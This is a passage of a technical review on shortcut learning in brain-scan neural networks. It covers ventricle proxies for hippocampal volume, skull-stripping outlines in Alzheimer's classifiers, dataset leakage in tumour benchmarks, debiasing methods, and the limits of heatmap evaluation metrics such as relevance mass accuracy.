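More data did not always help. In another version, the shape gave the right answer only 85% of the time. Combining the colour with a code in the pixels at the edge of the image was more accurate, but required memorising 100 patterns. The networks used the shape at intermediate sample sizes and switched to the code when they had enough images. With more data, networks therefore tend to learn the most accurate rule, whether or not it is the intended one. For raw hippocampal volume, that rule includes signs of head size from outside the hippocampus,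 so even unlimited data would not confine a network to the target region.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a brain-scan network gains by using the hippocampus. In the one-factor model, proxies alone could reach an R² of 0.45. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, raising that to 0.83 saves about 0.85 bits per scan, close to the saving in the coloured-digit task. But nobody seems to have estimated L for a rule that finds the hippocampus, so we can't use the formula to calculate whether 500 or 37,000 scans would be enough.

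Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on other images could reduce this difficulty, since the network would already have learned some of the complex features. The evidence from Şirin and colleagues is mixed. Of the large pretrained models they tested on photographs of terrain, DINOv3 relied only slightly more on coarse features than on fine ones, while CLIP relied heavily on coarse features.

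### Downsampled images

Researchers often shrink 3D scans to save memory. Şirin and colleagues tested the effect of shrinking ordinary two-dimensional images. They split each image into frequency components, which range from broad gradients of brightness to fine detail. They then removed one component at a time from the test images, measured how much accuracy fell, and repeated the test at lower resolutions.

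| Image size (pixels) | Contribution of the coarsest component, terrain photographs | Same, microscope images of bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 28% | 24% |
| 112 × 112 | 41% | 33% |
| 56 × 56 | 47% | 35% |

The networks had relied on broad shading, although finer detail predicted the answer better. When Şirin and colleagues removed some of the coarse components from both the training and the test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%.

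Downsampling a brain scan mixes neighbouring tissues within a voxel. The layer of white matter between the hippocampus and the ventricle is thin, so at a resolution of 2 or 3 mm it may blend into them, while the main body of the ventricle remains easy to see. At 2 mm, a hippocampus of 3.67 cm³ covers about 460 voxels, and one standard deviation in volume is only about 48 voxels.

But the resolution tests used images in which texture determines the class. On a benchmark of everyday objects, where shape matters more, removing coarse components raised accuracy by only 0.6%. Brain anatomy may be more like those everyday objects. For the hippocampus, the argument from blurring therefore seems stronger than the argument from these experiments.

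### What is known about the ventricles

Siegel and colleagues note in their supplement that a network predicting an ordinary IDP from a brain scan could in principle rely on the target region alone. But they warn that because brain regions are so highly correlated, a typical convolutional network predicting the volume of a small, furrowed structure may come to rely on structures more prominent in the image, such as the ventricles, especially if it has few scans to learn from.

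They present this as a risk and a reason to correct the targets, and they cite no experiment for it. They blanked out the hippocampus and retrained only with the corrected target, and they report no such score for the raw volume. No published study seems to have measured how much a network trained on raw hippocampal volume relies on the ventricles.

The networks trained by Siegel and colleagues may not be the most likely to learn the proxy instead of the target. The warning partly fits them, because the hippocampus is small and folded, while the ventricles are large and have strong contrast. But they were trained on about 37,000 scans at 1 mm resolution, and their R² of 0.83 is hard to explain without substantial use of the hippocampus. The warning applies better to a clinical study with a few hundred scans.

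The closest measurements come from networks that predict age. *Patch-based Brain Age Estimation from MR Images* (2020) describes separate networks for small blocks of the brain. Blocks that included parts of the ventricles and hippocampus gave average errors below three years, and some did better than a network that received the whole brain. In *Predicting brain age using Tri-UNet and various MRI scale features*, the whole brain did better, with an error of 4.98 years, compared with 6.95 for the hippocampus alone and 8.26 for the amygdala alone. Both studies measured how much information about age a region contains, but neither shows which regions a whole-brain network uses. Age also has no single target region that would make the others proxies.

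### An experiment that would measure it

To find out how well networks can do with proxies alone, researchers could train them to predict raw hippocampal volume from scans with the hippocampus blanked out. *Identifying Schizophrenia Using Structural MRI With a Deep Learning Algorithm* used a related method for diagnosis. It covered one of eight regions in every slice, retrained the network and measured how much worse the retrained network separated patients from healthy controls.

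The blanked-out area would have to be the same for everyone, because a mask fitted to each person's hippocampus would reveal its size. A mask with a 20 mm margin would also remove nearby parts of the ventricle, so a low score would not rule out the ventricles as a proxy, but a 2 mm margin could leave part of an unusually large or displaced hippocampus visible. The best approach would therefore be to try several widths, with and without the hippocampus on the other side.

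The masked score would show what a network can do without the hippocampus, which is not necessarily what it does when the hippocampus is there. For that, researchers could take the network trained on complete scans and fit its predictions ŷ on the test set to

ŷ = a + bH + cV

with all volumes in standard deviations. If the network measures the hippocampus accurately, c should be close to zero, because people with the same hippocampal volume should get the same prediction whatever the size of their ventricles. A negative c would mean that it underestimates the hippocampus in people with large ventricles. In the table of reading errors above, the ideal predictor with an R² of 0.82 has a c of −0.15, so a much lower value would suggest reliance beyond what the noise justifies. With 4,600 test scans, the uncertainty in c would be only about 0.02.

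Errors in the software's measurement of H would also move c away from zero, so researchers would need some hand-traced volumes as a check. V also stands in for everything that changes along with the ventricles, such as the width of the cortical grooves. To isolate the effect of the ventricles, researchers would have to alter them in the image while leaving the hippocampus unchanged.

Repeating the experiment with 500, 5,000 and 37,000 training scans, at 1 mm and 2 mm, would test the conditions described above. If Marty and colleagues' theory applies here, c should move towards zero as the number of scans grows. With four masking conditions, the test would require 24 networks, or about 48 days on a single processor at the two days per network that Siegel and colleagues report. The University of Tübingen's *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, a project that runs from 2026 to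 2028, is already developing localised targets and comparing explanation methods across network architectures, and could add this test with modest extra work.

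## Tests that have caught brain-scan models using shortcuts

Researchers have tested several diagnostic networks for shortcuts. The strongest evidence comes from retraining a network on altered data, or from changing the test images and measuring how its predictions change. A heatmap is weaker evidence because it reveals a shortcut only if it accurately shows which parts of the image the network used. Most of the main studies include both kinds of evidence, and for brain tumours the two conflict.

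### Alzheimer's disease and the outline of the brain

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, tested which image features a network needs to recognise Alzheimer's disease. They first posted the study in January 2025, describing it as a case of the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it. They used 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American study that shares its data.

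The researchers prepared every scan in eight ways. They either left the skull in or stripped it, and either kept the grey levels or turned the scan black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. A black-and-white scan shows shapes but no contrast between grey and white matter. For each version, they trained the same small network 30 times, with different data splits and starting weights.

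| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing all tissue contrast from scans without the skull lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. The low threshold keeps most of the tissue inside the brain, so a skull-stripped scan becomes something close to a silhouette. Networks trained on these silhouettes still reached 78.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With the skull left in, the same threshold gave only 62.5%. The outline left by skull-stripping therefore contains enough information to classify the scans almost as well as the full image does. This evidence comes from retraining, so it doesn't depend on a heatmap.

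Tinauer and colleagues found few statistically significant differences between the stripped versions, but this is weak evidence that tissue contrast contributes nothing. Each test set had about 300 scans from roughly 54 people, too few to reliably detect a three-point difference.

Whether the outline counts as a shortcut depends on what shaped it. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and a mask drawn around a shrunken brain may follow its widened grooves, making the outline a real sign of the disease. But the outline may also contain errors made by the stripping software. In 2022 the same group warned in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* that stripping creates new edges, that patients' movements might affect them, and that some stripping programs are biased by the type of patient. Tinauer and colleagues call the outline a shortcut in either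 case, which seems too broad. Testing the trained networks on scans stripped in several ways would help distinguish the two, because a network that detects real shrinkage should still work, while one that relies on a program's errors might not.

Other researchers have interpreted the benefit of stripping in the opposite way. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports that stripping raised the accuracy of an MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0%, and attributes the gain to removing the noise and irrelevant features that the skull adds. One result in the table supports this explanation. Turning the full head black and white at the high threshold raised accuracy from 71.1% to 78.0%, although it only discarded information. Some of the gain from stripping therefore probably comes from making the brain's boundaries easier to find, while the silhouettes suggest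 that another part comes from the outline itself.

The claim that a network trained on ordinary stripped scans uses the outline rests mainly on heatmaps. Tinauer and colleagues used a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions, and found most of the relevance at the edge of the tissue. The average heatmap for ordinary stripped scans correlated at 0.58 with the average heatmap for silhouettes, but the areas holding the top 40% of relevance overlapped by only 24% of their combined area. The retraining therefore shows that a network can diagnose from the outline, but the heatmaps are weaker evidence that it does so when the rest of the brain is available.

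### Alzheimer's disease and sex

A network can also use a patient characteristic that happens to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) first checked whether networks can recognise sex and race from a brain scan. On ADNI scans, a standard network recognised sex with F1 scores of 0.91 for women and 0.93 for men (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). For race, the scores were 0.98 for White and 0.77 for Black participants, but the test set included only 17 Black participants.

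They then built training sets in which sex or race largely coincided with the diagnosis, and test sets in which the pattern was reversed. Networks trained on the sex-biased data did clearly worse than networks trained on ordinary proportions, and their performance dropped more for patients than for healthy people. Accuracy generally rose for combinations of group and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for rare ones. Performance dropped less with the race-biased data, but there were too few Black participants to create an equally strong imbalance.

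The ordinary and biased networks had different test sets, which makes their overall scores hard to compare. A follow-up by the same group, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution*, used one test set for both, balanced by sex within each diagnosis. The training sets were as follows:

| Group | More balanced training set | Biased training set |
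|---|---|---|
| Healthy women | 433 scans (86 people) | 859 scans (174 people) |
| Healthy men | 449 scans (88 people) | 21 scans (4 people) |
| Women with Alzheimer's | 182 scans (57 people) | 8 scans (2 people) |
| Men with Alzheimer's | 225 scans (72 people) | 459 scans (140 people) |

In the follow-up, the researchers measured accuracy in whichever of the four groups did worst. It was lower for the biased network, though the gap was smaller than in similar experiments with chest X-rays and photographs of faces. Accuracy in the worst group improved as they added more of the rare combinations to the training data.

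This is also retraining evidence, and it shows that the make-up of the training set changes who gets a wrong diagnosis. It is slightly less clear that the network used sex to make the diagnosis, because with only two women with Alzheimer's to learn from, it may not have learned how the disease looks in women. A third training set could separate the two explanations by including only two women with Alzheimer's but also very few healthy women, so that being female no longer predicted good health. If accuracy for women with Alzheimer's recovered, the earlier errors would be due to the association with sex and not the shortage of examples.

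The follow-up also shows that finding sex encoded in a network isn't enough to show that the network uses it as a shortcut. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read a person's sex from the network's last internal layer. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random man above a random woman, was 0.79 for the most biased network and 0.76 for the balanced one, where 0.5 is chance. The two networks encoded sex about equally well but differed in how badly they performed on the rare groups.

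The scans offer several ways to recognise sex. Achara and colleagues did not register them to a template, so they probably preserved at least some of the difference in head size between men and women. To find out which regions mattered, the group turned to Grad-CAM heatmaps. They ranked 95 brain regions by their scores in three networks, namely the biased one, the balanced one and one trained to recognise sex. They then calculated, for every region,

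B = rank in biased network − rank in balanced network

P = rank in sex network − rank in balanced network

and correlated B with P. For the standard network, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 in two sex-biased training sets and 0.32 in the race-biased one. These figures look more impressive than they are, because both differences contain the balanced network's rank. If the three rankings were all equally similar to each other, B and P would still have a correlation of about 0.5. A test that allowed for this overlap confirmed the link for both types of network in only one of the two sex-biased sets. The follow-up instead removed from both rankings whatever they shared with the balanced network, and obtained a correlation of 0.89. That is a better calculation, but it still assumes that Grad-CAM assigns importance to the right regions.

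### Brain tumours and the source of the image

Public collections of brain-tumour scans create a simpler shortcut. The most widely used one, on the data-sharing site Kaggle, merges three older collections. Almost all of its images without a tumour come from one of the three, so a network could separate tumour from no tumour by recognising which collection an image came from.

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained a model made of many small decision trees to classify brain-scan images using only file properties, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished images with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.959. ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 0.967 from the images themselves, and the best of nine networks reached 0.989.

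Image networks receive only the pixels, resized to a standard grid, and not the file properties. But differences in resizing, brightness and framing also leave traces in the pixels. The experiment therefore shows that a high score on this collection is poor evidence that a network recognises tumours, though it doesn't show that the networks use these traces.

Vangala and colleagues infer from heatmaps that the networks were using signs of how the images were acquired. On average, about 28% of the total heatmap score lay outside the brain. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, tested the same idea by training six networks on a later release of the collection, then blanking out everything outside an approximate brain mask in the test images. The table compares each network's loss of accuracy with the share of its Grad-CAM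 score in the outer 10% of the image.

| Network | Grad-CAM score near the border | Accuracy lost without background (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 41.5% | 0.4 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 35.2% | 1.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 32.9% | 0.6 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 3.9% | 0.9 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.8% | 1.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.5% | 1.1 |

The networks with the brightest borders in their heatmaps lost no more accuracy than the others. DINOv2-L needed the background least, although a researcher looking only at the heatmaps would have concluded that it relied heavily on it. A possible reason is that the three networks at the top of the table are transformers, in which every image patch exchanges information with every other patch. By the late layers that Grad-CAM examines, a patch at the border may hold information that came from the brain.

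In the reverse test, Asare blanked out the brain and kept the background. Accuracy on the four classes (three types of tumour and no tumour) fell to between 26% and 40%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the background does contain a lot of information about the class. Simple classifiers trained on background-only images, using features from networks that had never learned the tumour task, reached 84% to 89%. Some of that information may come from the mask, because the blank area has the outline of the removed brain, like the silhouettes in the Alzheimer's study.

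These tests make it unlikely that the trained networks use the background as a shortcut, but the networks could still use differences in the brain's brightness or sharpness that reveal an image's source. Asare could tell which of two older collections a tumour image came from with 82% to 86% accuracy using the networks' internal features, compared with 71% for always naming the larger collection. As with sex, this shows that the networks encoded the source but doesn't establish whether they relied on it.

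### Duplicates and repeated patients

Overlap between the tumour collection's training and test sets also makes shortcuts of any kind harder to detect. Vangala and colleagues found that 28.8% of the official test images had a near-identical copy in the training set. Asare, using a somewhat looser definition and the later release, found 35.6%. Of the tumour test images they could trace to a patient, 95.5% in one study and 97.0% in the other came from someone who also had images in the training set.

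One would expect test scores to fall once the copies are gone, but the two studies disagree:

- Vangala and colleagues removed only the copies, and average balanced accuracy *rose* by 0.009.
- Asare removed both the copies and the images from patients known to be in the training set. Accuracy fell from 94.5–95.6% to 90.3–91.7% on the 773 images that remained.

Asare's figures imply that the networks made very few errors on the removed images. EfficientNetV2-M, for example, made 71 errors on the full test set of 1,600 images and 67 on the remaining 773, so it made only four on the 827 that Asare removed. It may have memorized the patients. But the removed images may also have been easier, because they included nearly all those from one older collection, on which every network was at least 98% accurate. Images from another collection, which probably has some wrong labels, were much harder.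 To check whether memorization explains the result, researchers could retrain the networks without the copies and repeated patients, then test them on the same 827 images. If accuracy stayed near 99%, those images were easier.

Vangala and colleagues tried to measure difficulty with two networks that had never been trained on these collections. One scored 3.5 percentage points higher on the copied images and the other scored 10.1 points lower, so the researchers rightly drew no conclusion from this comparison.

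Scans from another hospital would be a stronger test, as long as they are new. Asare used a separately published set from Bangladesh and found that 72% of its 5,941 images were near-copies of images in the Kaggle collection. On the 1,675 images that were neither copies nor repeats, the networks' accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0%. MedSigLIP-448 had been the most accurate on the validation images but was the least accurate here, scoring 17.8 points below its original test result. ViT-L/16 lost only 0.3 points, which suggests that at least some networks learned more than the source of the image. However, because the two sets overlap so heavily, even the images that differ may come from some of the same sources.

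### The ventricles

Evidence about anatomical proxies is much scarcer and mostly indirect. The Alzheimer's study gives a rough indication by comparing brightness thresholds. The ventricles contributed little to the heatmaps at the low threshold. They began to appear at the middle threshold, and the hippocampus at the high one. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the contrast around the ventricles is enough for a network to recognise the disease.

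The accuracies are only weak evidence for this. Moving from the low to the middle threshold raised accuracy on stripped scans from 78.1% to 79.6%, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The threshold also changed how other structures looked, so even this small gain can't be attributed to the ventricles alone.

The small gain also doesn't show that ventricles are unimportant, because Tinauer and colleagues used non-linear registration, which reshapes each brain to fit the template and so removes much of the difference in ventricle size between people. Siegel and colleagues used linear registration, which leaves that difference in place, so a network trained on their scans would be more likely to use it.

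*Headache classification and automatic biomarker extraction from structural MRIs using deep learning* describes a network trained on scans with 14 regions removed, including all the ventricles. The software outlined these regions separately in each person, so the holes left by the ventricles have the same size and shape as the ventricles, and the network could still measure them. Comparing this network with ones trained on complete scans would therefore not show how useful the ventricles are.

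Blanking out the same area in every scan would hide the ventricles' size, but it would also remove tissue around them, including part of the caudate. Researchers could instead digitally shrink or widen the ventricles in each scan and measure how an already trained network's predicted age or diagnosis changes. But the surrounding tissue has to move when the ventricles change size, so the researchers would have to show that the hippocampus and cortex kept their original volumes and that the editing left no visible traces.

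Patients with normal pressure hydrocephalus could provide a natural test of whether an Alzheimer's network relies on the size of the ventricles. In this condition, fluid widens the ventricles more than the loss of brain tissue would explain. High scores for these patients, even when their hippocampus was well preserved, would suggest that the network relied on the ventricles. The two diseases can occur together, so doctors would first need to rule out Alzheimer's by other means.

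For brain age, heatmaps are unlikely to settle the question, given that two methods disagreed about the ventricles in people with multiple sclerosis.

### Reducing the use of shortcuts

Simple remedies include keeping all of a patient's scans in the same data split, removing duplicates, and checking how well file properties alone predict the answer, which Vangala and colleagues estimate takes minutes. These steps don't stop a network from using a shortcut that remains in the training images.

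Müller and Berens compared methods that try to do so. Their networks summarised each image in four numbers, two for the diagnosis (z₁) and two for the confounder (z₂). The aim was to keep information about the confounder out of z₁. During training, most of the methods minimised

total error = classification error + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two pairs of numbers depend on each other, and λ sets how much this matters. One choice of D is distance correlation. It compares the distances between images in z₁ with those in z₂, and it is zero only if the two are independent. Another is an estimate of mutual information, the amount that one pair of numbers reveals about the other. Rebalancing, the other kind of remedy, shows the network rare combinations more often.

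The diagnosis and the confounder agreed in 95% of training images but disagreed in 95% of images in the hardest test set, so a network that relied on the confounder would usually be wrong on that set. The table gives the AUROC for the diagnosis as a percentage, where guessing would score 50.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88 | 46 | 74 |
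| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 |

The confounder was stroke thickness for digits, the patient's sex for X-rays, and an artificial image filter for retinal scans. Distance correlation did little for the X-rays without rebalancing. A likely reason is that z₁ and z₂ can't both be accurate and independent of each other when diagnosis and sex nearly always coincide, a conflict that rebalancing removes.

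For the X-rays, most of the improvement came from rebalancing alone. Adding distance correlation made sex much harder to predict from z₁ (accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, where 50% is guessing), but it raised the AUROC only from 84 to 85, well within the variation between training runs. So removing information about the confounder doesn't always improve the diagnosis much further.

Müller and Berens did not test the methods on brain scans, where they may work less well. Rebalancing needs enough examples of the rare combinations. In the sex-biased ADNI training set, it would have to repeat the same eight scans of two women with Alzheimer's, and a network could memorise them. The methods also need a label for each confounder, so they can't remove one that nobody has noticed, such as an error in skull-stripping.

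Ageing and disease affect the volumes of both the ventricles and the hippocampus. Researchers could use ventricle size, which is easy to measure, as the confounder for a network that predicts hippocampal volume. But making the predictions independent of ventricle size would also remove some real variation in the hippocampus, so even a network that measured the hippocampus perfectly would become less accurate at predicting its raw volume.

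## Why a heatmap on the wrong region cannot be scored

Several studies of shortcuts used heatmaps to identify which structures a network relied on, so it matters whether the heatmaps were accurate. A common check is to compare a heatmap with a ground-truth region, the part of the image that counts as the right answer in a benchmark, such as the hippocampus for a network that predicts hippocampal volume. But this comparison tests the heatmap's accuracy only if the network did use that region.

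Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) ran into this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* when they looked for a way to evaluate attribution methods. They considered measuring how much of the heatmap's score fell inside a box drawn around the object in a photograph. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, however, their own method also highlighted the leaf, which may have helped the network recognise the butterfly. They found that no test they could think of could distinguish a fault in the network from a fault in the attribution method.

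Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms instead, such as the rule that an input the network ignores should always get a score of zero. These axioms can expose a bad method without a benchmark, but they don't single out one correct heatmap. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated Gradients, their method, adds up the gradients on a straight path from the baseline to the actual inputs, and it gives all the credit to the first input. Another method averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, and it gives each input half. Both results are defensible, so there can be more than one reasonable answer to what a model used, even when its formula is fully known.

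### Four cases

Suppose for simplicity that a network predicts hippocampal volume from either the hippocampus or the ventricles, and that the heatmap highlights one or the other.

| Network uses | Heatmap highlights | Benchmark's verdict on the heatmap | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Hippocampus | Correct | Yes |
| Hippocampus | Ventricles | Incorrect | Yes |
| Ventricles | Ventricles | Incorrect | No, the heatmap is faithful |
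| Ventricles | Hippocampus | Correct | No, the heatmap is false |

If the network uses the ventricles, both verdicts are wrong.

Collecting more heatmaps doesn't show how often this happens. Let p be the share of networks that use the ventricles, and e the share of heatmaps that highlight the wrong one of the two structures. If such errors are equally common whichever structure the network uses, the share of heatmaps that pass the benchmark is

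pass rate = (1 − p)(1 − e) + pe

Suppose 68% of the heatmaps pass by highlighting the hippocampus. The method could be perfect, with 32% of the networks using the ventricles (p = 32%, e = 0). Or all the networks could use the hippocampus, with the method highlighting the wrong region 32% of the time (p = 0, e = 32%). Or p and e could both be 20%, in which case half of the heatmaps over the ventricles are faithful. Swapping p and e leaves the pass rate unchanged, so even an exact pass rate would not show how much of the failure comes from the networks and how much from the method.

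Researchers who study networks for graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, have found the same problem. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls it incorrect to score an explanation against a ground truth that the network doesn't rely on. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes how this mismatch can occur even without a proxy. A network might output "class 1" when it detects a certain pattern, B, and "class 0" otherwise. If the benchmark's ground truth for class 0 is another pattern, A, no faithful method can find it, because the network doesn't use A. A diagnostic network could likewise output "healthy" unless it detects signs of disease, and a faithful heatmap of a healthy brain might then have little to highlight.

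### Relevance mass accuracy

Real networks can use several structures at once, and real heatmaps spread their scores over many voxels. Benchmarks therefore often use relevance mass accuracy (RMA), which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced. It is the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the ground-truth region G. With absolute values, as Siegel and colleagues use it, the formula is

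RMA = Σ |Rᵢ| over voxels in G / Σ |Rᵢ| over all voxels

where Rᵢ is the score of voxel i. RMA ranges from 0 to 1. A heatmap that gives every voxel the same score has an RMA equal to the region's share of the image. A heatmap doesn't have to fill the region to get a high RMA, which Arras and colleagues intended, since a network may need only part of an object to recognise it.

Suppose a network draws 70% of its prediction from the ventricles and 30% from the hippocampus. A faithful heatmap divides its relevance the same way and has an RMA of 0.30. Another method always puts 90% of the relevance on the hippocampus, whatever the network does. Its heatmap has an RMA of 0.90, even though it is badly wrong about this network.

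If a share u of the prediction comes from the target region, a faithful heatmap has an RMA of u. Of two heatmaps, the one with the RMA closer to u is more accurate about the target's share. The heatmap with the higher RMA is therefore more accurate only if u is above the midpoint between the two scores. For RMAs of 0.5 and 0.7, the network would have to draw more than 60% of its prediction from the target region.

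For a raw volume, u is unknown. It is probably below 1 even in a good network, because the network needs signs of head size from outside the hippocampus. If so, tuning a method to maximise RMA would push it towards overstating the role of the hippocampus.

Arras and colleagues designed their benchmark to avoid this problem. They generated images of 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a plain grey surface and trained a network to answer questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The background is the same in every image, so it can't reveal the answer. They contrasted this with real photographs, where networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach and have reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape.

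Arras and colleagues still had to decide what counts as the right region, because a network looking for the tiny cyan sphere may also have to look at the other shapes to rule them out. They therefore scored each heatmap against two regions, one with only the sphere and one with all the shapes. They also often placed shapes close together, so that a network would be less able to recognise a shape from the empty space around it.

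The edge of the hippocampus poses a similar problem, because a network needs the fluid or white matter just outside it to find where the hippocampus ends. Siegel and colleagues widened their ground-truth regions by 2 mm for this reason. The wider region may include some fluid from the ventricle's inferior horn, so a heatmap could score higher for highlighting part of the proxy.

### When the target is the most conspicuous structure

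RMA can also be too high when the network does use the target region. A program that ignores the network and traces edges in the scan might put 60% of its score on the ventricles, which have long, sharp edges, and 3% on the hippocampus. The resulting "heatmap" would have a respectable-looking RMA of 0.60 for a network that measures the ventricles, but 0.03 for one that measures the hippocampus.

An attribution method that simply highlights edges would get the same undeserved credit. Siegel and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did disproportionately well on large, high-contrast structures such as the ventricles, which fits this explanation. But size could also explain the result, because even a diffuse heatmap will put more of its score on a larger region by chance.

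Trivial answers can score well on other benchmarks too. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre of a photograph does well in a test of whether a heatmap's highest score lies on the object. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* reports that picking parts of a graph at random can recover the ground truth in some existing datasets.

A benchmark should therefore include an edge detector as a baseline that methods must clearly beat. Researchers could also apply each method to two networks trained on the same scans, one for the ventricles and one for the hippocampus. If both networks are accurate but their heatmaps look the same, the method is probably responding to the scan rather than the network.

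### Six methods and multiple sclerosis

This problem can affect realistic studies, as it did in Siegel and colleagues' multiple sclerosis experiment, where LRP and SmoothGrad disagreed about the ventricles. Networks that predict age from brain scans often overestimate the age of people with diseases that damage the brain. The usual interpretation is that the network mistakes the effects of the disease for ageing. If so, comparing heatmaps of patients and healthy people might reveal which effects the network is confusing with ageing.

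Researchers trained a network to predict age from about 26,700 brain scans of people without a neurological or psychiatric diagnosis. The scans were T2-FLAIR images, in which fluid appears dark and the damaged patches typical of multiple sclerosis appear bright. The researchers then computed heatmaps for 142 patients and for controls matched on age, sex, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background.

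From each heatmap they kept only the positive scores, which they took to mark whatever raised the predicted age. They blurred the result by 8 mm and divided it by its own 99th percentile, so that heatmaps from different people were on a similar scale. For every voxel, they then fitted

score = a + b × diagnosis + c × age + d × sex

where b is positive if the voxel scored higher in patients than in comparable controls. They kept only the differences that remained significant after correction for the number of voxels.

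Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a layer of ReLU units. DeepLift compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference scan and divides up the resulting difference in the prediction.

| Methods | Scores around the ventricles in patients | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation | Higher than in controls | Enlarged ventricles raised the predicted age |
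| SmoothGrad, DeepLift, Input × Gradient | Lower than in controls | The network discounted the enlarged ventricles |

A second network, with different starting weights and a different order of training scans, produced the same conflict, so the conflict was not an accident of one training run. Using absolute values instead of positive scores gave similar results. Statistical significance can't resolve the conflict, because it shows only that a method's heatmaps differ consistently between patients and controls, and a method with a consistent bias would pass that test.

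Both conclusions are plausible, so looking at the heatmaps doesn't settle it either. A network could easily use wide ventricles as a sign of age. Siegel and colleagues suggest that it could also have learned to discount the disease's effects from undiagnosed or early cases in its training data. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since only 142 of about 45,000 volunteers had a diagnosis. But healthy people of the same age also differ in ventricle size, so a good network might learn to give less weight to ventricles that are too large for the rest of the brain.

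The lower scores are harder to interpret because each heatmap was divided by its own 99th percentile. High scores on the damaged patches could therefore make the ventricles look less important in patients, even if the ventricles' original scores were unchanged. For SmoothGrad, a positive score means that brightening the voxel would raise the predicted age, not that the voxel raised it.

The difference between sensitivity and contribution doesn't explain how the six methods split, though it could explain why SmoothGrad and LRP disagree. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction between Guided Backpropagation and LRP, yet the two agree here. Input × Gradient and DeepLift divide up the prediction, as LRP does, but agree with SmoothGrad.

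How the methods treat negative values fits the split better. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation set them to zero, and the LRP rules that Siegel and colleagues used either drop negative contributions or handle them separately. The other three methods let positive and negative effects cancel inside the network. If wide ventricles activated some units that raised the predicted age and others that lowered it, LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation might show mainly the increase. This is only a hypothesis, and the heatmaps can't confirm it.

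Age has no single target region, so nobody could have calculated an RMA for these heatmaps. A benchmark that treated the ventricles as the correct region would have favoured methods that highlighted them, without showing whether the network used them.

### Does high accuracy resolve the ambiguity?

Böhle and colleagues argue that the better a classifier is, the more likely it is to use meaningful patterns. Their network distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 88% accuracy, and its LRP heatmaps gave high scores to the hippocampus and other parts of the temporal lobe, which the disease is known to affect. The argument is reasonable when the alternative is a network that has learned almost nothing. But the networks that Tinauer and colleagues trained on little more than silhouettes of the brain reached 78%, so a network can be fairly accurate without most of the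 anatomy that doctors would look at.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, worked out when accuracy does prove that a network used a region. They took photographs of two bird species and kept each label with probability r, swapping it otherwise. A network that recognises the birds perfectly can then expect an accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

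Next, they altered part of each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to the images in one class. A network's expected accuracy can exceed p* only if it uses the alteration. With r = 0.7 and 200 test images, a network that doesn't use the watermark has about a 0.1% chance of reaching 80% accuracy.

The relevant measure is therefore how far the model's accuracy exceeds what is possible without the region. Siegel and colleagues' R² of 0.83 for raw hippocampal volume is probably higher than a model could reach without the hippocampus. If so, a heatmap with no score on the hippocampus would be wrong, but heatmaps with 30% or 90% of their score there could still be right.

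Showing that a network *could* succeed with a particular region also does not prove that it used that region. In an experiment in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the background of a photograph gave away the label, and the attribution methods highlighted the background. According to Zhou and colleagues, the experiment counted only the background as correct because a network could reach high accuracy with it alone. When they checked the dataset, they found that a network could also reach high accuracy with only the animal. The correct answer was therefore uncertain, even though the experimenters had created the shortcut themselves.

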